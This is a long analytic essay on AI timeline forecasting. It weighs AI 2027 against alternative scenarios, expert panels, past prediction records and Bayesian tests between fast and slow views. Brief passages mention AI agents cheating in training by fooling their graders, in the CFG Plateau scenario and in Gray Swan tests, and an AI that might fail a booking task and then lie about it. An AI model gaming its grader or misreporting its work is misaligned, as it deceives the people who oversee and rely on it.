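Allowing more time also makes the outcome more likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about one chance in five that events move at least that quickly. A slower version of the same chain would miss the scenario's dates but reach the same outcome. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the quantities they could measure was running at about 65 percent of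 the predicted pace. That alone would put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. However, they were grading their own work, and AI's contribution to research, which matters most for the next steps, was behind schedule.

### What the detail is for

If detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, forecasters need a reason to include it. *AI 2027* gives two. Concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right, whereas claims about the future are often too vague to check. Writing out the whole picture also raises questions that forecasters wouldn't otherwise have considered.

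Kokotajlo explains the second reason in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). He accepts that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. But he finds that a possibility that seemed absurd can turn out to make sense at every step, and that one that seemed reasonable can have plot holes he can't fix. He also thinks people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoffs would misunderstand each other less if each described what they expected to happen.

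The order in which a scenario is written also matters. Kokotajlo (2021) objects in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He wrote that essay one year at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the year before, and he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* the same way.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, and critics have made use of the detail. Dean's chip forecasts and the scenario's robot numbers are specific enough for others to check against real factories. But these reasons don't make the story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but were highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability. Marcus similarly complains that the scenario describes one future vividly without giving the likelihood of the alternatives.

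### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong contributor graded 35 of its predictions:

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions graded fully right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024. The correct ones included predictions of the computing power of the largest training run in 2024 and that AI revenue would soon cover the cost of training. The grader thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society. The grades are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI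 2027*.

Some of the mistakes are relevant to the later scenario. Kokotajlo expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse, and he agrees he overestimated how fast companies could build them. He denies overestimating physical change in general, and points out that he correctly predicted no boom in self-driving cars. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into rival political camps, which he now thinks was probably wrong. He foresaw capable AI agents in 2025, but thought developers would train them on games such as Diplomacy. Developers instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

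The record also shows why the probability that every detail comes true is a poor measure of a forecast's value. About 54 percent of the 35 predictions were fully right. If each prediction had independently had a 54 percent chance of being right, the chance of all 35 being right would have been about one in two billion. Yet a reader who dismissed the essay because of those odds would have missed its forecast of the rise of chatbots and agents.

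It is harder to say how much this success should count in favour of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo says it should count to a limited extent. The new scenario covers fewer years but more technological change. The 2021 essay had to anticipate the move from models that predict text to chatbots, and then to models that reason at length and act as agents. *AI 2027* also depends on large teams of agents, models that learn continuously, new designs and an unprecedented acceleration of research. Forecasters also get more attention after one of their forecasts succeeds, so a single good record is weaker evidence than it looks.

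### Slow forecasts have steps too

A forecast of gradual change can also depend on many things going a certain way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. For that to happen, five decades in a row must pass without AI overtaking people at nearly all work. If each decade had an independent 80 percent chance of passing without this happening, the chance for all five would be 33 percent. If some lasting limit on what AI can learn might hold it back in all five decades, the chance could be 55 percent, by the same calculation as before.

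Slow forecasts have one advantage, since a single obstacle may be enough to make them right. Suppose a rapid scenario faces four independent obstacles, each with a 30 percent chance of preventing it. The chance that at least one does is 76 percent. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who judge by scenarios tend to underestimate the chance of this kind of failure. A careful plan's success is easy to picture as a single story, but the plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

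A critic can exploit this by listing more obstacles. If ten independent obstacles each have a 30 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 97 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that small overestimates build up in a long list of alternatives, just as small underestimates build up in a long chain of steps. The same applies to someone who defends a rapid scenario by listing ten ways to reach superintelligence. An obstacle that lasts only two years, such as a shortage of memory chips, would mean that the dates in *AI 2027* were too early, but it wouldn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor were right.

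### A procedure for the reader

The following steps apply these points to one outcome, with invented figures.

1. Write down the outcome, with a definition and a date. For example, "by the end of 2029, AI is better than the best human AI researchers at all of their work".
2. Cross out every event that the outcome could happen without. Here that removes the robots, the theft and the committee's vote.
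3. Take the remaining steps in order. Before estimating each one, suppose that the earlier ones have happened and consider what that would have taught you. If full automation of coding has a 70 percent chance, and the rest of AI research then has a 70 percent chance of following in time, the path has a 49 percent chance.
4. Add the other routes, counting only cases in which the first one fails. If they would succeed in a tenth of those cases, the total is 54 percent.
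5. Merge two steps and estimate them as one. If your direct estimate for coding and research together is 65 percent instead of 49, work out which of the separate estimates you no longer believe.
6. Estimate the chance that the outcome doesn't happen by the same date, using the same care about its steps. The two answers have to add up to 100 percent. If you get 54 percent for the fast forecast and 70 percent for the slow one, at least one of them is too high.

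## Comparing the alternative scenarios

Several people who doubt the dates in *AI 2027* have written their own scenarios, which deserve the same tests. A slow scenario should be specific enough to be proved wrong, and it should explain why whatever slows AI down would keep doing so as AI improves.

Only some of the alternatives are replies to *AI 2027*. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) is a direct reply that lists predictions for the end of 2027. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started work on the five scenarios in *The future of AI* in August 2024 and finished them in April 2025. These scenarios are not wholly independent of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who gave feedback, and CFG used the compute projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit. *Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario about robots, borrows the company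 name OpenBrain from *AI 2027* but doesn't argue against it.

Governments have commissioned scenarios too. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against, and updates a set that the office first developed in 2023. Such a set does not have to predict anything, and CFG decided against giving its own scenarios probabilities. CFG's scenarios range from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so together they cover almost every outcome, though any one of them could be wrong.

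| Scenario | Period | Where it leaves the rapid story | What slows AI | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunt | To end of 2027 | AI doesn't take over coding | The design of language models | Wrong about scientific breakthroughs, right so far about humanoids |
| CFG: Plateau | 2025–2029 | AI doesn't take over research | Too little data, and agents that cheat in training | Wrong about a plateau by late 2026 |
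| CFG: Big AI | 2025–2028 | AI speeds up research but can't lead it | A lack of original ideas, and a focus on products | Agents are about a year ahead of it |
| titotal's *Slopworld 2035* | To 2035 | AI stays mediocre but spreads widely | Poor quality | Not yet due |
| *Android Dreams* | 2023–2045 | Robots take over physical work slowly | Too little training data for robots | First job lost to a robot, due in 2026, unconfirmed |
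| Karger and colleagues: slow, moderate and rapid | To 2030, with effects to 2050 | Growth stays low even with very capable AI | Slow diffusion, infrastructure and an ageing population | Programming ability is ahead of the slow scenario |
| CFG: Diplomacy | 2025–2032 | Governments restrain AI research | An international agreement after a crisis | Main crisis not due until late 2027 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | To 2040 | Governments restrain AI research | An agreement between the US and China | A recommendation, so not scored |

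### If language models stop improving

Taylor Lunt, a programmer, expects language models to plateau because he thinks they are good only at shallow thinking. He defines shallow thinking as recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic. Deep thinking, in his view, happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific idea.

Lunt blames the models' design. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece it passes information through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). It can't solve a problem that takes more steps than it has layers in one pass. The model can write down its intermediate reasoning, but Lunt compares this to a person who has to stop every ten seconds, write one word, and then forget everything except the words on the page. He concludes that superintelligence will require a different design,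 which would be hard to train.

Lunt's predictions are specific enough to test, and one has already proved wrong. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof also counts against Lunt's explanation, because it takes far more than 96 steps. Writing down intermediate reasoning seems to get a model much further than he expected, unless Anthropic's models no longer have the design he described.

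Two of his other predictions look wrong with a year to go. He expected people to widely acknowledge that language models were plateauing, but METR finds that time horizons are doubling faster than before. He also said AI would not meaningfully improve itself, but METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. He has been right so far that AI would not fully automate AI research and that useful humanoid robots would not emerge. These successes are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2028 and 2031.

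Lunt also objects to how *AI 2027* estimates the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher. *AI 2027* gives a 15 percent chance that there is no gap, and otherwise guesses that human researchers would need two to five years to cross it. Lunt asks why it should be five years rather than a month or a thousand years. The criticism is fair, but he admits that his own forecasts also rest on intuition.

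In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress slows for a different reason. Developers run out of good internet text, so they train agents by trial and error, with software that grades each attempt. The agents learn to fool the grader instead of mastering the task, and each new subject needs a new grader. By late 2026 progress has slowed, and a shortage of investment stops companies from training larger models.

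Gray Swan's tests show that agents do cheat, but cheating has not stopped them from improving. The money did not run out either, since the IEA expected five technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026. The scenario also has two outcomes for its most important prediction. In early 2027, the leading company trains a model with five times as much compute as any public model. The model disappoints in one ending and revives the boom in the other, so one ending will fit however such a model performs.

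### Useful AI that doesn't take over research

CFG's Big AI scenario is closer to *AI 2027*. The two are almost the same at first, with AI making AI research about 50 percent faster by early 2026. They then diverge, as agents in Big AI speed up engineering but can't come up with promising hypotheses. In one of Big AI's two endings, the leading companies also care more about products and keeping users than about raw capability.

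The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but not the research, which gives this some support. In the same ending, computer science enrolment falls by 2028, and Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that American undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by more than 12 percent that autumn.

But agents are improving faster than the scenario allows. In it, they manage projects of several hours, with frequent guidance, by the end of 2027. If METR's usual ratio holds, the best models could already complete tasks of nearly seven hours 80 percent of the time in November 2026. CFG also doesn't explain why AI would still lack good hypotheses while its other abilities improve. The turn towards products is a better explanation, but it depends on every leading company making the same choice. If one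 company focused on research instead, as OpenBrain does, the others would have to follow or fall behind.

The blogger titotal's *Slopworld 2035* depicts a world where mediocre AI is widely used. Firms might adopt agents that fall short of the earlier reliability threshold because someone else may pay for the agents' mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent needed a success rate of 94.5 percent to replace a worker when each error cost $1,000. If customers bear nine-tenths of that cost, the firm loses only $100 per error, and the required success rate falls to 54 percent.

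A bad system can therefore spread for as long as the people it harms can't make the firm pay, though courts and regulators could change that. Hospitals also widely used a sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases, which suggests that buyers don't always notice poor quality. The scenario's assumption that AI will still be mediocre in 2035 is less likely, given how much AI improved in 2026.

### Robots that learn one trade at a time

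*Android Dreams* accepts that AI will reach human level at computer work soon after 2029, but expects robots to take until 2045 to do work worth half of the world's GDP. The delay comes from a shortage of data. The largest collection of robot actions is less than 0.01 percent of the size of the internet, which language models learned from.

In the scenario, a company called Waytek starts by automating package sorting in 2026. Its staff operate the robots remotely to record the movements, and the robots learn to imitate these until they reach about 80 percent of human performance. Towel folding and basic food processing follow, each after months of new recording, and by 2030 Waytek has more than 100,000 robots at work. A rival, Noumena, trains its robots on videos of ordinary workers, which takes a few $75 cameras instead of a $5,000 exoskeleton. Noumena can move into farming and construction,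 but it still has to film every new trade. General-purpose robots arrive only in the 2030s, when OpenBrain finds a way to train them on ordinary video.

Learning one trade at a time need not be slow if many companies do it in parallel. Suppose there are 400 physical trades, and a company needs six months to record and automate each one. Ten companies, each working on one trade at a time, would need 20 years to finish, but a hundred would need only two. *Android Dreams* describes thousands of firms collecting such data, so the delay in its scenario must have another cause, such as workers who refuse to be filmed or the time it takes to build the robots.

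The weakest part of *Android Dreams* is its account of what happens after 2029. Once AI can do any computer work as well as a person, OpenBrain could put many copies of it to work on robot training, as happens in *AI 2027*. *Android Dreams* says only that the company's researchers solve the problem "after some time". It explains why human researchers would find robots hard, but not why AI researchers would need so long.

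Its earliest prediction was that an AI-controlled robot would replace a human worker by 2026. Binder's account of robots folding laundry and assembling boxes that August suggests that they had the skill for simple jobs, but not that any of them had replaced a worker.

### What the expert panel expects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute about three scenarios for 2030, from October 2025 to February 2026. The panel included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, though nobody had to be using it yet.

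In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and cuts research that took years to months or days. The panel gave the probability that each would be the closest match to 2030:

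| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Annual US growth in 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 4.5% |

The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios 62 percent between them, and expected 5.3 percent growth in the rapid one. A world like *AI 2027* would count as rapid, so 14 percent is roughly the most that the average economist could give to superintelligence by 2030. (Only about one in forty of the experts invited ended up in the sample, and those who answered may not be typical.)

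Even if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by only 3.5 percent a year two decades later, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do, rather than of how soon it would arrive. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

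The panel's most extreme forecasts are far apart. Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, gave the rapid scenario a 49 percent chance and the slow one 3 percent, and predicted median growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. Over those 20 years, the economy would become about 258 times larger at that rate, compared with about twice as large at 3.5 percent a year.

The institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), lists the economists' reasons for expecting slow growth. The need for human labour would hold back some sectors, firms would take years to adopt new tools, power stations and data centres would take years to build, and the population would age. These are good reasons to expect modest growth in the slow and moderate scenarios, but they are less convincing in the rapid one, where robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people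 and could make up for shortages of workers and builders. An economist who still expects 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s has to explain what would stop firms from using such robots for almost 20 years. Regulation or war might stop them, but that explanation relies on a political forecast.

Official and academic projections are lower still. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. They also cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will make American GDP only 1.5 percent larger by 2035.

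### How the experts' forecasts have fared

The institute also runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and some of its forecasts can already be scored. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post about the first results, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the hardest open problems in mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis was one of them. If the chance was the same every year, the forecast implied less than a 10 percent chance of success by November 2026.

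Only 23 percent of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the test's hardest tier in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

The experts underestimated agents as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert predicted that the best 80 percent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. With a horizon of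 nearly seven hours in November, doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all five-day programming jobs. If "almost all" means 90 percent and five days means 40 hours, models on the same trend would reach that level between late 2027 and mid-2028, depending on which of Ord's formulas is right. Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but models would still meet the 2030 deadline with the extra year and a half of delay that Naam's figures imply. The scenario also requires robots and laboratories, which may well take longer.

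So far, the experts have underestimated what AI can do but have been about right on how fast people adopt it. The median LEAP forecast was that generative AI would assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. The share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026, and if the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 18 percent during 2030. This supports the normal technology view of diffusion, but is little evidence about the speed of AI research.

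Between the first LEAP survey in mid-2025 and the one in spring 2026, experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The median expert thought AGI was 80 percent likely to arrive this century, and the median date if it does was 2050. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent or more of the tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

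In a widely repeated LEAP result, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario when 2030 came. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. The figure is not a probability, because someone who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that most would choose another, would give the same answer. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

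### Slowing down on purpose

In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, AI begins to accelerate its own improvement, but governments slow the process down. Safety tests on an American model cause alarm, a second incident in late 2027 increases public pressure, and states begin to plan a global monitoring agency. By 2032, either a licensing system keeps AI safe or cooperation has broken down.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed version of this idea. *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".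 Scott Alexander calls the plan a road map in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten).

The delay in the plan comes entirely from policy, so it isn't evidence that chips, experiments or factories would slow AI down by themselves. The delay lasts only while both governments enforce the agreement. One reader commented that the plan seems to assume American leaders will believe in a race to superintelligence by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies.

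Even this slower path would be very fast by the standards of the economists' panel. World GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. In the panel's rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55 percent of American adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050.

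## Choosing observations that tell the fast and slow views apart

An observation helps a reader choose between a fast view of AI and a slow one only if one view made it more likely than the other did. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the fast view is right) / (chance if the slow view is right)*

Even a dramatic result is weak evidence if both sides expected it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader gives the fast view a 25 percent chance, and AI then masters another hard benchmark. If that was 95 percent likely under the fast view and 80 percent likely under the slow view, the reader's estimate rises only to 28 percent. Suppose instead that the reader watches whether AI agents start finishing week-long research projects without human help by a given date, which is 60 percent likely under the fast view and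 10 percent likely under the slow view. The estimate then rises from 25 to 67 percent if it happens and falls to 13 percent if it doesn't.

### What both camps expected

Both camps expected AI to master most benchmarks. The clearest record of this is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought the authors together and wrote the first draft.

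| Shared prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unreliable at tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Not yet due, but the *AI 2027* side has become much less confident of it |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Not yet due, and employment has changed little |
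| AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Looks wrong already in mathematics |

The authors thought it possible that a single AI system, without tuning for particular tests, would beat human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. AI can master such tests quickly, as it did with the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026.

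The two sides disagree about what high benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could fix the software bugs in a benchmark better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that a gap exists between test scores and useful work but think it is smaller. They consider some tests, such as the research engineering benchmark RE-Bench, important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. A high score on RE-Bench would therefore do little by itself to settle the disagreement. It would be more informative to see whether AI companies still needed as many human researchers a year or two after AI had mastered the benchmark.

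The prediction about flights concerns the worst failures rather than the average result. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a trip to London for someone who wanted Paris. The prediction was that even in 2029 an AI might get lost in a website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent on a test of operating ordinary computer programs suggests that AI is still some way from a travel agent's reliability.

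### The mathematical results of 2026

The prediction about independent discovery has fared worst. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that AI had already solved one Millennium Prize problem with a computer-checked proof before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Riemann proof was a collaboration, and Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

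A result from December came closer to independent discovery. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

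Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what "independently" means. If it means finding the decisive idea without human help, AI did so in mathematics more than two years before the date in the joint essay. If it also means choosing which questions are worth asking, these proofs don't show that AI can do this, because mathematicians had chosen the questions decades earlier.

The proofs count somewhat in favour of the fast view, because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had agreed "only barely" with the predictions for early 2029. They count much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to learn slowly where tasks are hard to simulate and mistakes have serious consequences, because neither condition applies to mathematics. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. A run of AI discoveries in a field that depends on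 slow experiments would be much stronger evidence against his and Narayanan's view.

### A forecast of 2027 again

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward sharply on 10 November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think it will likely arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

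Their main reason was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). By their calculation, that speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model.

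They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

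The dates are close together, but they are not independent, because most of the methods rely on recent data from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is still responsible for 80 percent of the increase, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6 times. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed to predict the acceleration, and the cause of that failure was not found.

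Their forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. In the joint essay, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Five months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. They are right to change their minds when the evidence changes, but a forecast that has moved this much in 19 months could easily move again.

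### What each side has got wrong

Sceptical forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and related technologies. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions since resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved this in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

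The same forecasters were too optimistic about physical technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines that year were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes, but the machines captured 10,000. Two technologies are a small sample, but these mistakes are a reason to trust the dates for research in *AI 2027* more than its dates for robots.

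People who follow AI closely have underestimated it too. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and within weeks she thought her forecasts about software engineering were much too conservative.

The fast side's best-known mistake was overestimating what agents would do in 2025. Sam Altman predicted that they might join the workforce that year. Newport recalls that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, expected ChatGPT to start filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, and that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Outside programming, none of this happened in 2025.

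Some early predictions in *AI 2027* were also wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that it predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. Its prediction of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly too low, as revenue reached about $20 billion.

Its record on AI's contribution to AI research is harder to score. In an early 2026 exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the scenario team's own estimate of this contribution was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted. A team member replied that nobody can observe the contribution directly, and that the figure was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how large the contribution had been in April 2025. By November the team thought AI's contribution was ahead of the scenario. Some of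 that swing was real acceleration, but some came from better data and revised guesses, so both results call for caution.

A good short-term record is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about long-term risks. Most individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

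### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks the fast side has the better record on capabilities. He divides the fast view into claims about automated research, superintelligence and its effects on the world. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and scale.

Williams defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts these claims. He doubts them partly because changes this large and fast almost never happen, so anyone predicting one needs unusually strong evidence. But he finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive. He argues that they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual. The strongest arguments give no reason to doubt the direction of change, so he thinks sceptics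 have to take seriously the possibility that the fast side is right.

Williams's distinction fits most of the objections to *AI 2027*. A shortage of memory chips, a cautious hospital or a lack of gearboxes would delay the scenario's outcome without changing where AI is heading. The distinction fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can prevent AI from gaining power, because that is a disagreement about where AI is heading. Both sides expect AI to keep improving, so further evidence of improvement is of little use for judging how fast it will change the world. Evidence about what limits the speed of that change is more useful.

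### Measurements that separate the two views

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also said that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. A reader can test the first claim by looking at research inside AI companies and the second by looking at the wider economy.

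Neither side has set precise thresholds for most of the measurements below, so the table gives what each view implies:

| Measurement | Fast view | Normal technology view | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the pace of AI research | Keeps rising through 2027 | Levels off as other steps limit it | About 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| Long research tasks on which agents need human help | Become rare during 2027 | Remain common | More than half at OpenAI |
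| Length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time | Catches up with test results | Stays far behind them | About 12 minutes at OpenAI |
| Experts' verdict on open-ended research by AI | Acceptance by late 2027 | Mostly rejection | Both projects rejected, July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours that AI assists | Jumps from 2028 | Rises gradually | 6.3%, mid-2026 |
| Employment | Falls sharply from 2028 | Changes slowly | Little overall change |
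| Robot production | Millions a year during 2028 | Grows over decades | About 16,000 humanoids in 2025 |

The AI Futures Project now prefers to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers rather than from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they don't know what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. Speed-ups are closer to what the scenario describes, but estimates of them usually depend on what staff say about their own productivity, and METR's 2025 trial found that programmers can believe AI is helping when it is slowing them down.

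Human help is easier to count. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune (2026), people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built the "research intern" it had promised, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If, by then, agents still need help with half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, that will be strong evidence against the fast view.

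The 12-minute figure comes from Naam's comparison. His extrapolation of METR's trend gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own staff's work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. An agent with a 12-minute horizon could still sometimes complete several days' work, because it can succeed at a few long tasks and fail at more than a fifth of short ones. Naam also found that the gap between the extrapolations and OpenAI's data widened between June and October, as the normal technology view would predict. But his comparison leaves out Anthropic, which may be ahead.

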